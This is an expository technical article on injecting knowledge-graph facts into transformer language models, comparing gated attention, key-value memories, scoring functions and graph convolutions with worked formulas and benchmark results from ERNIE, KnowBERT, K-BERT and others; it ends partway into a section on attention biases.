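# Injecting structured knowledge into neural language models: attention, key-value memories, scoring functions and graph convolutions

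## Knowledge graphs, transformers and four ways to connect them

Knowledge injection supplies a neural language model with facts from a structured source, usually a knowledge graph, so that its output depends on those facts as well as on its training text. A language model already holds many facts in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, but nobody can look up a single fact there or correct it easily. A knowledge graph covers far less, but each fact is a separate entry that a person can read, add or delete. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, give this contrast as the reason researchers in medicine, where errors can do serious harm, keep trying to join the two. The methods for joining them differ mainly in where the facts enter the model's computation.

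### Triples, ConceptNet and ATOMIC

A knowledge graph is a set of facts in which nodes stand for entities or concepts and labelled edges stand for relations between them. Each fact is a triple of the form (subject, relation, object). For example, "a dog is an animal" becomes (dog, isA, animal), and the order matters because the reversed triple is false. *Combining pre-trained language models and structured knowledge* (Colon-Hernandez, Havasi and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a graph as a set of nodes, a set of relation labels and a set of edges, where each edge is one such triple.

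ConceptNet, one of two graphs that recur in research on everyday knowledge, links ordinary words and phrases. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 21 million edges and over 8 million nodes, about 1.5 million of them English. Its core set of 36 relations includes UsedFor, PartOf and AtLocation. Most of the edges (18.1 million) come from Wiktionary, but much of the everyday material comes from Open Mind Common Sense, a project in which volunteers typed in things that everyone knows. A node is usually a word with all its meanings together, so "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb share one. This makes it easy to match a word in a text to its node, but also easy to pick the wrong meaning.

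ATOMIC covers events and records what people probably intended, felt or did next. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) collected its 877,108 triples by showing crowd workers 24,313 short event descriptions and having them fill in nine kinds of if-then relation. For the event "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", the relation xIntent leads to "PersonX wanted to be nice", and oWant, which covers what others want next, leads to "PersonY will compliment PersonX back". When other workers checked a sample, they accepted 86.2% of the entries. Only 47,356 of ATOMIC's 309,515 nodes occur more than once, so most of its facts are attached to a single event and do not form longer chains.

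### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and a token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in every text, apart from information about its position, and the layers then add information from the surrounding words.

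Hidden states exchange information through attention. From each hidden state a layer computes a query, a key and a value, three vectors that it obtains by multiplying the hidden state with three learned matrices. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every key, which gives one score per key. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

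Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

If two keys have scaled scores of 2 and 0, their values get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12 in the sum. Attention divides the dot products by √d because they tend to be large for long vectors, and large scores push the softmax towards weights near 0 or 1, where gradients are small and the model learns little.

The formula doesn't require the keys and values to come from the same text as the queries. The translation model of Vaswani and colleagues already takes its queries from the sentence it is producing and its keys and values from the sentence it is translating, which is now called cross-attention. Replacing the source sentence with vectors for facts turns the same formula into a way of injecting knowledge. However, the weights sum to 1 whatever the scores are, so a token must spread its full weight over the facts even when all of them are irrelevant.

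A layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Leaving normalisation aside, a token's hidden state at any depth is therefore the sum of its starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It makes inserting a new module into a trained model easier, because the module can add another term to the sum. As long as that term is zero, the model computes exactly what it did before.

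Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words in a large body of plain text. BERT, the model behind many of the early injection experiments, learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) hid 15% of the tokens and trained the model to restore them. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a specific task with labelled examples. For BERT, this changes all 110 or 340 million weights, depending on the version. Developers can instead freeze the pretrained weights and train only a small added module. Colon-Hernandez and colleagues describe one family of such modules, adapters, which start out passing their input through almost unchanged. Freezing makes results easier to interpret, because any change in the output must come from the module.

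BERT is an encoder. Each token can attend to the words on both sides, and the model outputs hidden states, which a further layer turns into a decision. GPT models generate text one token at a time, and each token attends only to those before it. The usual way to answer a multiple-choice question with BERT is to join the question to each option, encode each pair separately, and compute one score per option. A generator can simply write its answer. Much of the early evidence on knowledge injection comes from encoders, while the large models now in wide use are generators.

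### Grounding a question in the graph

Using a knowledge graph first requires connecting the text to the relevant part of the graph. This step, called grounding, consists of matching words in the text to nodes and retrieving the triples around those nodes.

Ma, Francis and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering*, work through an example. The question is at what kind of place a revolving door, besides being convenient for people going both ways, also serves as a security measure. The options are bank, library, department store, mall and New York, and the right answer is bank. For each option, their procedure searches ConceptNet for triples that have one end in the question and the other end in the option. Many nodes are phrases that rarely turn up word for word, so a node counts as present if more than half of its words occur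 in the text:

(number of words in the node that occur in the text) / (number of words in the node) > 0.5

A two-word node such as "revolving door" therefore needs both its words to match, and a three-word node needs two. If ConceptNet records a part of speech, that has to match as well. The search returns seven triples. Five have the form (revolving door, AtLocation, X), one for each option, where X is bank, library, mall, New York or store (for the option "department store"). The other two are (security, IsA, department), found for department store, and (bank, RelatedTo, security), found for bank.

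Five of the seven triples don't help choose an answer, because every option has an AtLocation triple. Knowing that revolving doors are found in banks doesn't distinguish banks from libraries. The triple (bank, RelatedTo, security) favours the right answer, but RelatedTo is one of the vaguest relations in ConceptNet. Counting triples wouldn't help either, because department store also has two. Its second triple seems to be an accidental match, because security can be a department within a company and the option contains the word "department".

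The overlap comes from how the benchmark was built. The question belongs to *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018), a set of 12,247 questions based on ConceptNet. Its creators took a source concept and three target concepts that share one relation to it. For each target, crowd workers wrote a question that the other two targets would not answer. The workers then added two more wrong options, one chosen from ConceptNet concepts with the same relation to the source and one they made up. At least four of the five options therefore have the same relation to the source concept by design. AtLocation alone accounts for 47.3% of the questions. The dataset's construction also excluded RelatedTo and IsA triples, and the only two retrieved triples that differ between options are of these types. Retrieval from ConceptNet will therefore find something for almost every question, but much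 of it cannot decide the answer. A system that improves on CommonsenseQA has to use the retrieved facts that do distinguish the options, or something other than the facts.

On other benchmarks grounding can fail outright. Zeng and colleagues examined systems that answer medical exam questions using the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of medical vocabularies covering 3.49 million concepts. They inspected the preprocessed data that the developers of one much-copied system, QA-GNN, had released for the MedQA benchmark. The linking software had found no concept in 3.3% of the questions and 58.8% of the answer options, which are short and give a linker little context. When no concept is found, the released code always inserts the same placeholders, the amino acid serine for questions and ethanol for answer options. More aggressive software leaves only about 1% of options unlinked,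 but its links are less accurate. When Zeng and colleagues checked its links for 40 options by hand, 35.6% were correct, against 46.7% for the more cautious tool.

Word matching seldom finds entries in ATOMIC, because they are whole phrases about "PersonX". Ma and colleagues instead used COMET, a language model trained on ATOMIC that generates new triples for a given sentence. For a dialogue in which a woman remarks that her long drive to work is on a decent road, COMET produced the reaction "happy". COMET's triples are predictions, and nobody has checked them the way Sap's crowd workers checked the originals.

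### Four mechanisms and a simpler alternative

Once the triples are in hand, they have to reach the model. A list of four ways to do this appears in a book chapter by Oltramari, Francis and colleagues (2020), *Neuro-symbolic Architectures for Context Understanding*, where "neuro-symbolic" means combining neural networks with explicit symbols such as triples. The list takes up one sentence of their introduction:

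- Gated attention compares a token's hidden state with a vector for each retrieved triple and adds the weighted sum to that hidden state, with a gate, a learned value between 0 and 1, setting how much gets in.
- A key-value memory stores each fact in two parts, for instance (revolving door, AtLocation) as the key and "bank" as the value, and returns to the hidden state the values whose keys best match a query from the text.
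- An extrinsic scoring function is a separately trained model that rates each answer option from graph knowledge, and its rating joins the language model's own score at the output.
- A graph convolution gives each node a vector, updates it from the vectors of its neighbours (for "bank", those of "revolving door" and "security"), and hands the result to the language model or to the layer that scores the options.

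Attention and key-value memories are closely related. A memory lookup commonly uses the same softmax weighting as attention, and differs mainly in storing different things in the key and the value. Unlike the other three methods, a scoring function leaves the hidden states unchanged and can only shift the final choice. Graph convolutions offer the most flexibility in where knowledge enters the model, because the vectors they produce can be added at the bottom as extra input, in the middle, or at the top.

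Even among methods called "attention", facts can enter the model at different points. In the system of Ma and colleagues, the attention over triples comes after all of BERT's layers and before the layers that compare the answer options. Other methods add facts to the residual stream halfway up the model.

Only one of the six works that Oltramari and colleagues cite for their list dates from after 2018, the year BERT appeared, so most of the list describes techniques from before pretrained transformers became the standard starting point. The chapter recommends attention, which "seems to be the better choice for pre-trained language models such as BERT", but the experiments behind that advice compared attention with further pretraining on knowledge and did not include the other three mechanisms.

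The list omits the simplest approach, which is to write the triples out as text ("revolving door at location bank, bank related to security") and put them in the model's input along with the question. Chen (2023), in *Large Knowledge Model*, calls this the simplest strategy for input-level injection because it leaves the architecture unchanged and works with off-the-shelf models, but he objects that flattening a graph into a word sequence loses part of its structure. How much that matters surely depends on the graph. Seven triples, each one step long, have hardly any structure to lose, so a special module is worth building only if it outperforms the written-out version.

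### What counts as transfer

Which of these mechanisms transfers best to pretrained transformers depends on what "transfer" means. Here, a mechanism transfers if it meets two conditions. First, the model with the module must do better than the same model without it, after comparable training. Second, the improvement must depend on the facts supplied, so that it shrinks or disappears when the module receives facts from a different question.

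The second condition, with irrelevant facts, is needed because a module adds new trainable weights along with the facts, and those weights can improve results by themselves. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026) measured this effect for a gated cross-attention module on questions that require combining several pieces of evidence. The module raised the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given answer and the correct one, from 0.188 to 0.221. With concepts taken from other questions, the score was 0.213. About three quarters of the gain therefore remained without the right knowledge, but a reader who saw only the first two scores would have credited all of it to the graph.

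In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and Nardini (2026) studied G-Retriever, in which a graph network produces extra input vectors for a large language model. They found that these vectors were almost identical for different graphs. A fixed vector, learned in training without access to the graph, did as well or better on all three benchmarks they tried.

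A good mechanism can still fail the second condition. If grounding returns the wrong entities, such as serine and ethanol, the mechanism never receives the correct facts, and neither attention nor convolution can recover them. Zeng and colleagues point out that published scores describe whole pipelines of linking, retrieval and injection. A fair comparison of mechanisms therefore has to use the same graph and the same grounding.

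## Attention and gates over retrieved facts

After grounding returns a few triples, attention can combine them into one vector, and a gate can control how much of that vector enters the model's representation of the text. Researchers first tested this combination in recurrent networks, which preceded transformers and read a text one word at a time, carrying a hidden state forward. The calculation is the same for a transformer's hidden states.

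### The calculation step by step

Take a single token with hidden state h and n retrieved triples. An encoder turns each triple into a vector f_j of the same length as h. A score then measures how well triple j fits the token, for instance

s_j = hᵀWf_j

where W is a learned matrix. The softmax converts the scores into weights, and the weights give a blend u of all the triples:

α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

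u = Σ_j α_j f_j

Finally, a gate g mixes the blend with the hidden state:

g = σ(w·[h; u] + b)

h′ = (1 − g)h + gu

Here [h; u] is the two vectors joined end to end, and w and b are learned. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate can be one number or a vector with a separate value for each dimension of h. Another common version, h′ = h + gu, keeps all of h when adding the facts.

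For the option "bank" in the revolving-door question, grounding found (revolving door, AtLocation, bank) and (bank, RelatedTo, security). Suppose these triples score 1 and 2 for the token "bank". Their weights are then e¹/(e¹ + e²) = 0.27 and e²/(e¹ + e²) = 0.73, so the blend consists mostly of the security triple. With a gate of 0.9, the token's new hidden state is 24% location triple, 66% security triple and 10% old state. With a gate of 0.1, the shares are 3%, 7% and 90%, so the new state stays close to the old one.

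Scores of −5 and −4 would give the same weights, 0.27 and 0.73, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Two triples that both fit the token badly can therefore get the same weights as two that both fit well. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports a widely discussed view that this property explains why ordinary transformers put a large share of their attention on the first token of a text.

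The gate is meant to correct this, but it doesn't receive the scores. It has to learn to detect a bad match from h and u alone. The formula makes this harder because it adds a term computed from h to a term computed from u, without ever multiplying the two vectors together.

### Putting "none of these" into the softmax

Another solution is to score the option of using no fact alongside the facts. Yang and Mitchell (2019), in *Leveraging Knowledge Bases in LSTMs for Improving Machine Reading*, did this in a recurrent network that labels the people, places and organisations in a text. Knowledge can be harmful in their example sentence, "Santiago is charged with murder," because a knowledge base may list Santiago as a city but not as a person's name. They therefore added a "sentinel", a vector computed from the text, which gets its own score. The weights of the facts and the sentinel sum to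 1, so a high score for the sentinel leaves little weight for the facts.

On ACE2005, a collection of news and web texts, the network reached an F1 score of 88.0 when given the start and end of each name. The same network without outside knowledge scored 86.0, and a version that received the knowledge as yes-or-no features scored 86.9. The comparison doesn't include a version with attention but no sentinel, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from letting the network ignore retrieved facts.

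A slot that competes in the softmax and a gate that multiplies the result are closer than they appear. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, prove that they are the same operation when the extra slot contributes nothing to the sum. If the empty slot has score b₀, the weight of triple j becomes

exp(s_j) / (Σ_k exp(s_k) + exp(b₀)) = α_j · σ(log Σ_k exp(s_k) − b₀)

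which is the ordinary softmax weight times a sigmoid gate. In the bank example, an empty slot with a score of 0 acts as a gate of 0.91, and one with a score of 4.5 acts as a gate of 0.10. This gate does depend on the absolute scores. If the triples score −5 and −4 and the empty slot stays at 0, the gate falls to 0.02, although the ratio between the two triples hasn't changed.

### Bauer and colleagues: gated paths from ConceptNet

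Bauer, Wang and Bansal (2018) presented the best-known gated system for everyday knowledge in *Commonsense for Generative Multi-Hop Question Answering Tasks*. They worked on NarrativeQA, where a system reads a story summary of up to about 1,000 words and writes an answer to a question about it. The answer often depends on a connection that the summary leaves out. They checked a sample of questions by hand and judged that 42% needed outside knowledge.

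Their system retrieves chains of triples instead of single triples. It builds a tree of ConceptNet edges from each concept in the question in four steps. The first edge must lead to a concept in the story, and the second to another concept in the story. The third can lead to any concept in ConceptNet, which allows the path to include outside knowledge, and the fourth must lead back to a concept in the story. One such path runs from "lady" to "church", "house", "child" and "their".

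This produces far too many paths, so the system scores the nodes. The score of a concept in the story is its number of occurrences divided by the story's length, on the assumption that important concepts occur often. The system scores concepts from the unrestricted third step by normalised pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often ConceptNet connects a concept to the preceding three than chance would predict. A softmax then normalises each node's score against those of its siblings. The system also adds the average score of a node's two best children to the node's own score, so that a promising continuation raises the scores of the nodes before it. Starting from the question concept, the system keeps the two best children at every step, which gives at most 2⁴ = 16 full paths. It then adds shortened versions of these paths.

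The selected paths vary a lot in quality. One question is about the shore where Michael's "corpse" washes up, while the story uses the word "body", and the path from "corpse" to "body" links the two. The same list contains a path from "up" to "wind" to "her" to "person", in which ConceptNet supposedly records "wind" and "her" as antonyms.

The paths enter through what Bauer and colleagues call the Necessary and Optional Information Cell. Their network goes over the story three times, and each time it first updates every word's hidden state c_i with information from the question. The cell then turns each path into a vector v_j by joining the vectors of its words and passing them through a learned layer. It scores every path against every word:

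S_ij = w₁·c_i + w₂·v_j + w₃·(c_i ⊙ v_j)

The sign ⊙ means multiplication dimension by dimension. The first term is the same for all paths, so it cancels in the softmax over paths. The second can favour a path whatever the word is, and only the third measures how well word and path fit together. The softmax over the paths gives a blend, which the cell mixes with the word's state:

z_i = σ(W_z[blend_i; c_i] + b_z)

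output_i = z_i ⊙ c_i + (1 − z_i) ⊙ blend_i

Here z multiplies the text and 1 − z multiplies the facts, so a value of z near 1 keeps the facts out, the opposite of the gate g above.

The cell raised the Rouge-L score on the test set from 41.49 to 44.16. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Four other automatic measures also rose. Human judges who compared 100 pairs of answers preferred the version with knowledge in 23 cases and the version without it in 15, and saw no difference in the rest. On WikiHop, a benchmark whose questions mostly require facts about named entities, test accuracy rose only from 57.5% to 57.9%.

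The most informative experiment kept the cell but replaced the selected paths with random relations from other questions. The network scored 44.9 on the validation set without any paths, 48.0 with paths selected for the right question, and 45.2 with the random relations, which was not a significant improvement over using no paths. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on the content of the paths, as the second condition for transfer requires. Single edges from the question to the story didn't help either, scoring 44.0. This is a good result for gated attention, but the underlying network was recurrent and used word vectors from the pretrained recurrent model ELMo, so the result is weak evidence about whether a pretrained transformer would benefit as much.

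It also doesn't isolate the gate, since every version with paths in these experiments had one. Bauer and colleagues plotted the gate's values over several stories. In the first pass, the facts entered mostly at words close to those that also occurred in the paths, and by the third pass they were concentrated on words that mattered for the question. The plots rescale the values within each pass, so they show where the facts entered but not how much of them entered.

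### The injection cell of Ma and colleagues

Inspired by Bauer's design, Ma and colleagues connected ConceptNet to BERT. Their cell first rewrites each triple as a pseudo-sentence, such as "revolving door at location bank". BERT's embedding layer converts the words to vectors, and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads in both directions, combines them into one vector per triple. A learned matrix then resizes these vectors to the length of BERT's hidden states.

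Let K be the matrix of triple vectors, with one row per triple, and T the output of BERT's last layer, with one row per token. The cell computes a table S with a score for every token and triple, using the same three-part formula as Bauer's cell, which researchers call trilinear attention. It then uses S in both directions:

A_m = softmax(S) K

A_t = softmax(S) softmax(Sᵀ) T

The first line gives every token a blend of triples, as before. In the second line, each triple also distributes weight over the tokens, and each token receives a blend of the tokens that its triples attend to. For example, "door" may put most of its weight on the AtLocation triple, which may put its weight on "revolving", "door" and "bank". The row for "door" in A_t then contains part of the hidden state of "bank", so the triple connects a word in the question to a word in the answer option.

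The last step joins four matrices side by side and passes them through a learned layer:

T_out = ReLU([T; A_m; T ⊙ A_m; T ⊙ A_t] W_a)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The result, T_out, replaces BERT's output in the layers that compare the answer options with one another. For ATOMIC, Ma and colleagues replaced the event in each triple with the person speaking, so a triple about the road becomes "W, react, happy". They also injected the triples for the dialogue separately from those for the answer options.

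The cell sits on top of BERT and leaves the structure of its inner layers unchanged, so a triple cannot influence how an earlier layer represents an ambiguous word. Later designs such as *Beyond Prefixes* (2025) instead put gated attention to facts between the layers of a language model.

The cell also has no sigmoid gate, although papers often class it as gated attention. In *Generalizable Neuro-symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering*, Oltramari, Francis and colleagues (2022) repeat the fourfold list of mechanisms, which starts with "attention-based gating mechanisms". They cite Bauer's work for this first entry, then present the cell of Ma and colleagues as their own use of attention. The comparison layers further up do contain a gate, but it mixes each answer option with information about the other options and doesn't control the facts separately.

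The cell uses the matrix W_a instead of a gate, and W_a is the same for every token and every question. Training can make W_a give the facts little influence in general. W_a can't reduce their influence on a single question as directly as a gate can, although ReLU and the products with T allow some variation. BERT's own output also passes through W_a, which starts out untrained, so the cell alters that output from the start of training. In the bigger version of BERT, whose hidden states have 1,024 dimensions, W_a alone has about 4.2 million weights. The cell raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by about three points, but a module of this size could improve a score without any useful facts.

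### Is gating better than simpler ways of combining?

Margatina, Baziotis and Potamianos (2019), in *Attention-based Conditioning Methods for External Knowledge Integration*, compared gating with two alternatives in an otherwise identical recurrent network. Their knowledge consisted of word lists, not triples. Six dictionaries supplied up to 99 numbers per word, for example how positive it is or which emotions it expresses. These numbers, c_i for word i, influence how much attention the word gets when the network sums up a sentence. The three methods differ in what they pass to the attention score:

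- Concatenation joins the two vectors and applies a learned layer: tanh(W[h_i; c_i] + b).
- Gating uses the dictionary numbers to scale each dimension of the hidden state by a factor between 0 and 1: σ(Wc_i + b) ⊙ h_i.
- An affine transformation uses them to scale and shift the hidden state without limits: γ(c_i) ⊙ h_i + β(c_i), where γ and β are learned linear functions.

The table gives their results, averaged over ten training runs. SST-5 reports accuracy and the others F1.

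| Benchmark | No dictionaries | Concatenation | Gate | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 (sentiment, film reviews) | 43.5 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 43.2 |
| Sent17 (sentiment, tweets) | 68.3 | 68.6 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| PsychExp (emotions) | 53.2 | 54.3 | 53.4 | 53.1 |
| Irony18 (irony, tweets) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| SCv1 (sarcasm, forums) | 64.1 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 60.3 |
| SCv2 (sarcasm, forums) | 74.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.0 |

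Margatina and colleagues conclude that gating is the best of the three methods and improves results consistently. Gating and concatenation both beat the network without dictionaries on all six benchmarks, but their averages differ by only 0.02 points. Gating beats concatenation on three benchmarks, ties on one and loses on two, mostly by less than the variation between training runs. On PsychExp, simply appending the dictionary numbers to the input vectors scored 57.1, much better than any of the three.

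The affine method did worst of the three on all six benchmarks, even though gating is a special case of it, with no shift and with scales between 0 and 1. On SCv1, which has only 1,000 training examples, the affine method scored almost four points below the network without dictionaries. Margatina and colleagues suspect that its extra capacity hurts on small datasets.

A much larger experiment also supports using a bounded gate, though it involved no outside knowledge. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained language models with up to 15 billion weights and put a gate directly after the attention step. A sigmoid gate lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.026 to 5.761. Using the same 201 million extra weights for more attention queries lowered it only to 5.953. Replacing the sigmoid with SiLU, which has no upper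 limit, gave 5.822, and adding the SiLU term instead of multiplying by it gave 5.821. Limiting the gate to values below 1 therefore seems to have mattered more than multiplying. The gate also cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, as one would expect if the model had been using that token as a makeshift empty slot.

For knowledge injection, this result is a warning as well as an encouragement, because the gate improved transformers that received no facts at all.

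### When every retrieved fact is irrelevant

Retrieved facts are often irrelevant. Bauer and colleagues inspected the selected paths for 50 test questions and found them relevant for 48%. For another 36%, the paths were irrelevant but the question needed no outside knowledge. A gate is most useful for these questions, because closing it lets the network answer from the story as if it had retrieved nothing. The remaining 16% needed outside knowledge that the paths didn't contain. For those, a gate can at best let the network do as well as it would have without ConceptNet.

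Wrong facts can also look relevant. In the revolving-door example, the accidental match (security, IsA, department) shares one word with the question and another with the option "department store", so it may well get a high attention score and pass the gate. A gate is also unlikely to block the five AtLocation triples, which are true and on topic but don't help to choose an option.

A gate also cannot select one relevant fact from a mostly irrelevant set, because it acts on the blend after the softmax has mixed the facts. A relevant triple with a score of 3 gets 88% of the weight next to one irrelevant triple with a score of 1, but only 27% next to twenty of them. With twenty, opening the gate lets in mostly noise, and closing it to block that noise also blocks the relevant triple.

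Gollapudi and colleagues saw this effect at a much larger scale, with a small language model searching for the right document among 10,000 in its input. The right document was among the model's top five answers for 0.2% of queries. Adding an empty slot to the softmax raised this to 9.0%, multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the number of documents raised it to 44.5%, and restricting attention to a shortlist of documents raised it to 47.5%. Lists of retrieved triples are far shorter, so the dilution should be milder, but filtering the triples before the softmax can still reduce it, which a gate after the softmax cannot do.

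The choice of source can matter even more. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Structural Attention Tax*, added ConceptNet triples to the prompts of two language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral's last layer gave 10.3% of its attention to relevant triples and 7.7% to unrelated ones, so attention barely separated the two. Simple rules for when to supply triples, such as only when the model's confidence in its answer was low, changed accuracy by at most two points. On HotpotQA, whose questions are based on Wikipedia, replacing the triples with Wikipedia passages raised Mistral's accuracy from 24.5% to 61.5% and LLaMA's from 26.5% to 58.0%. The passages also differed from the triples in length and style, and each figure comes from only 200 questions, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

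## Adding knowledge attention inside a pretrained transformer

Ma and colleagues place their cell above BERT's last layer. A module inserted between two layers changes the input of every layer above it, so those layers can use the facts. This placement is also riskier, because pretraining fitted each layer's weights to the hidden states that the layers below it produce, and a new module with random weights changes those hidden states.

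Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations* that if the pretrained weights can change during training, the layers above a new module receive large gradients early on. These layers are likely to drift further from their pretrained values than the layers below, and training may fail altogether. Freezing the pretrained weights prevents the drift, but it also prevents those layers from adapting to the altered hidden states.

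### Starting from an unchanged model

The remedy is a module that contributes nothing at the start of training. Let H be the hidden states between two layers and U the signal that the module computes from the facts. The module passes on

H′ = H + gU

where g is the gate. If g = 0, H′ equals H, and the model's output stays the same whatever the random weights in the module make of U. Researchers call this identity preservation at initialisation, because the module starts out as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

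*Flamingo* (2022), which feeds images to a frozen language model through cross-attention, sets g = tanh(α) and starts the learned number α at 0, so g also starts at 0. *Zero-Gated Cross-Attention* (2026) uses the same formula in large frozen models such as Falcon-40B. In a check, the outputs with and without the untrained module were identical.

The gate's starting value matters as much as the formula. A sigmoid gate never quite reaches zero, but a bias of −4 starts it at about 0.018, so a signal as large as the hidden state changes that state by less than 2%. *Structure-augmented LLMs for High-Level Synthesis Pragma Optimization* (2026), which adds graph information to a language model that tunes hardware designs, uses the blend gU + (1 − g)H. This also reduces to H as g approaches 0. But with a bias of 0 and small random weights, a sigmoid starts near 0.5, and the blend would replace half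 of every hidden state with noise.

A closed gate can still learn. For g = tanh(α), the gradient of the loss L is

∂L/∂α = (1 − tanh²α) · (∂L/∂H′ · U)

At α = 0 the first factor is 1, its maximum, so the gate can start to move at once. The gradients of the weights inside the module all contain the factor g, so they are zero in the first step and become useful only after the gate has moved. If g and U both start at zero, the gradients of the gate and of the module's weights all vanish, and the module never learns.

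The gates can be slow to change. In *Scalable and Accurate Self-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning* (2023), fine-tuning on a small video-captioning dataset moved them by less than 0.05. A network without pretraining scored 20.8 points below a pretrained one when its gates started at 0, but only 5.3 points below when they started at tanh(1), about 0.76. In the 3-billion-weight version of *Flamingo*, by contrast, the gates grew quickly from zero. Starting the gates at zero protects the pretrained model, but it can greatly limit what the network learns from a small training set.

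### Three designs from 2019

Three early designs brought facts into BERT's layers without a gate of this kind, and each handled the disturbance differently.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, merged hidden states with vectors for named entities. (Baidu released an unrelated model called ERNIE in the same year.) The entity vectors came from TransE, a method that learns a vector for every entity and relation so that subject plus relation lies close to object. Its training data were 24 million Wikidata triples. Linking software finds the entities in a text, and each of the upper six layers combines a token's vector w with the vector e of its entity:

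z = GELU(W₁w + W₂e + b)

w_new = GELU(W₃z + c)

GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU. These formulas have no term that passes w on unchanged, so the new weights at first distort the vectors of all tokens, even those without an entity, for which the term W₂e is omitted. Zhang and colleagues continued BERT's pretraining on English Wikipedia, about 4.5 billion tokens, with an additional task of matching tokens to entities.

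On FewRel, where a model has to name the relation between two entities in a sentence, ERNIE had an F1 score of 88.32, compared with 84.89 for BERT. FewRel's own facts were removed from the graph beforehand. ERNIE scored 85.79 when fine-tuned without entity vectors, keeping about a quarter of its gain over BERT. On GLUE, a collection of general language tasks, ERNIE did about as well as BERT.

KnowBERT, the model of Peters and colleagues, adds its result to the hidden states instead of replacing them. The module begins by choosing entities. For each phrase that may name one, such as "Prince", a fixed procedure supplies up to 30 candidates. A small neural network scores each candidate from two numbers, its prior probability p and the dot product of the phrase vector s with the entity vector e:

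score = MLP(p, s·e)

The module discards candidates below a threshold, applies the softmax to the rest and adds the weighted sum of their vectors to s. Because the filter comes before the softmax, even a large number of poor candidates can't reduce the weight of a good one. If no candidate passes, the module adds a special "null" vector. In the next step, which Peters and colleagues call recontextualisation, every token attends to all the phrase vectors, so information about Prince can reach words elsewhere in the text. A final layer resizes the result and adds it to H.

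This amounts to H + U without a gate, and U isn't zero at the start. Peters and colleagues first trained KnowBERT's entity linker with everything else frozen, then trained the whole model. They placed the module between layers 10 and 11 of BERT's 12, after a lower position had given worse results for one of their two knowledge sources.

The test of factual recall used 90,000 Wikidata facts written as sentences, such as "Adidas was founded by Adolf Dassler", with one of the two names hidden. The mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right word comes first, 1/2 when it comes second and so on, rose from 0.09 for BERT to 0.31 for KnowBERT with both Wikipedia and WordNet. KnowBERT with WordNet alone reached 0.22, even though WordNet is a dictionary that links word senses and contains little about who founded which company. BERT had trained on the same text for this comparison, so part of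 the gain probably came from the added weights or from the training in entity linking. The Wikipedia vectors came from page descriptions, not from a graph. Vectors based on Wikidata's relations had brought no improvement in early experiments.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *K-BERT*, added no module at all. They inserted triples into the sentence and restricted which tokens can attend to each other. With the triples (Tim Cook, CEO, Apple) and (Beijing, capital, China), the sentence "Tim Cook is visiting Beijing now" becomes "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting Beijing capital China now". K-BERT makes up for the broken word order by numbering the words as if the insertions branched off. "Is" keeps position 3, directly after "Cook", and "CEO" gets position 3 as well. A visibility mask M then keeps the branches apart:

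softmax((QKᵀ + M)/√d)V

M is 0 for two tokens in the same branch and −∞ for any other pair, which makes the attention weight between them zero. The original sentence is one branch, and each triple forms another with the entity it describes. Within a layer, "Apple" can therefore influence "Cook" but not "visiting", which can pick up the information from "Cook" in the next layer. If the graph has no triples for a sentence, K-BERT computes the same result as BERT with the same weights.

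K-BERT has the same 110 million weights as BERT, so extra capacity can't explain its gains. In finding medical terms in Chinese patient records, a medical graph raised F1 from 92.5 to 94.2. A general encyclopaedic graph reached 93.8, so most of the gain didn't require the specialised one. Without the mask, K-BERT did worse than plain BERT at choosing answers to legal questions, an effect Liu and colleagues call knowledge noise. Zhang and Zhang later described something similar in prompts, where the repetitive format of triples draws the model's attention regardless of their content. *Graph-KV* (2025) applies K-BERT's graph-based attention and shared position numbers to current large language models.

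### Concept-Grounded Attention: a bias on the attention scores

A mask either allows or forbids attention between two tokens, whereas a bias, which is a number added to the attention score, can make tokens attend more to those whose concepts are close in the graph. *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026) adds several such biases to pretrained language models. The biases based on random walks through the graph are zero between tokens of the same node, so they don't change the pretrained model's attention within a node's text.

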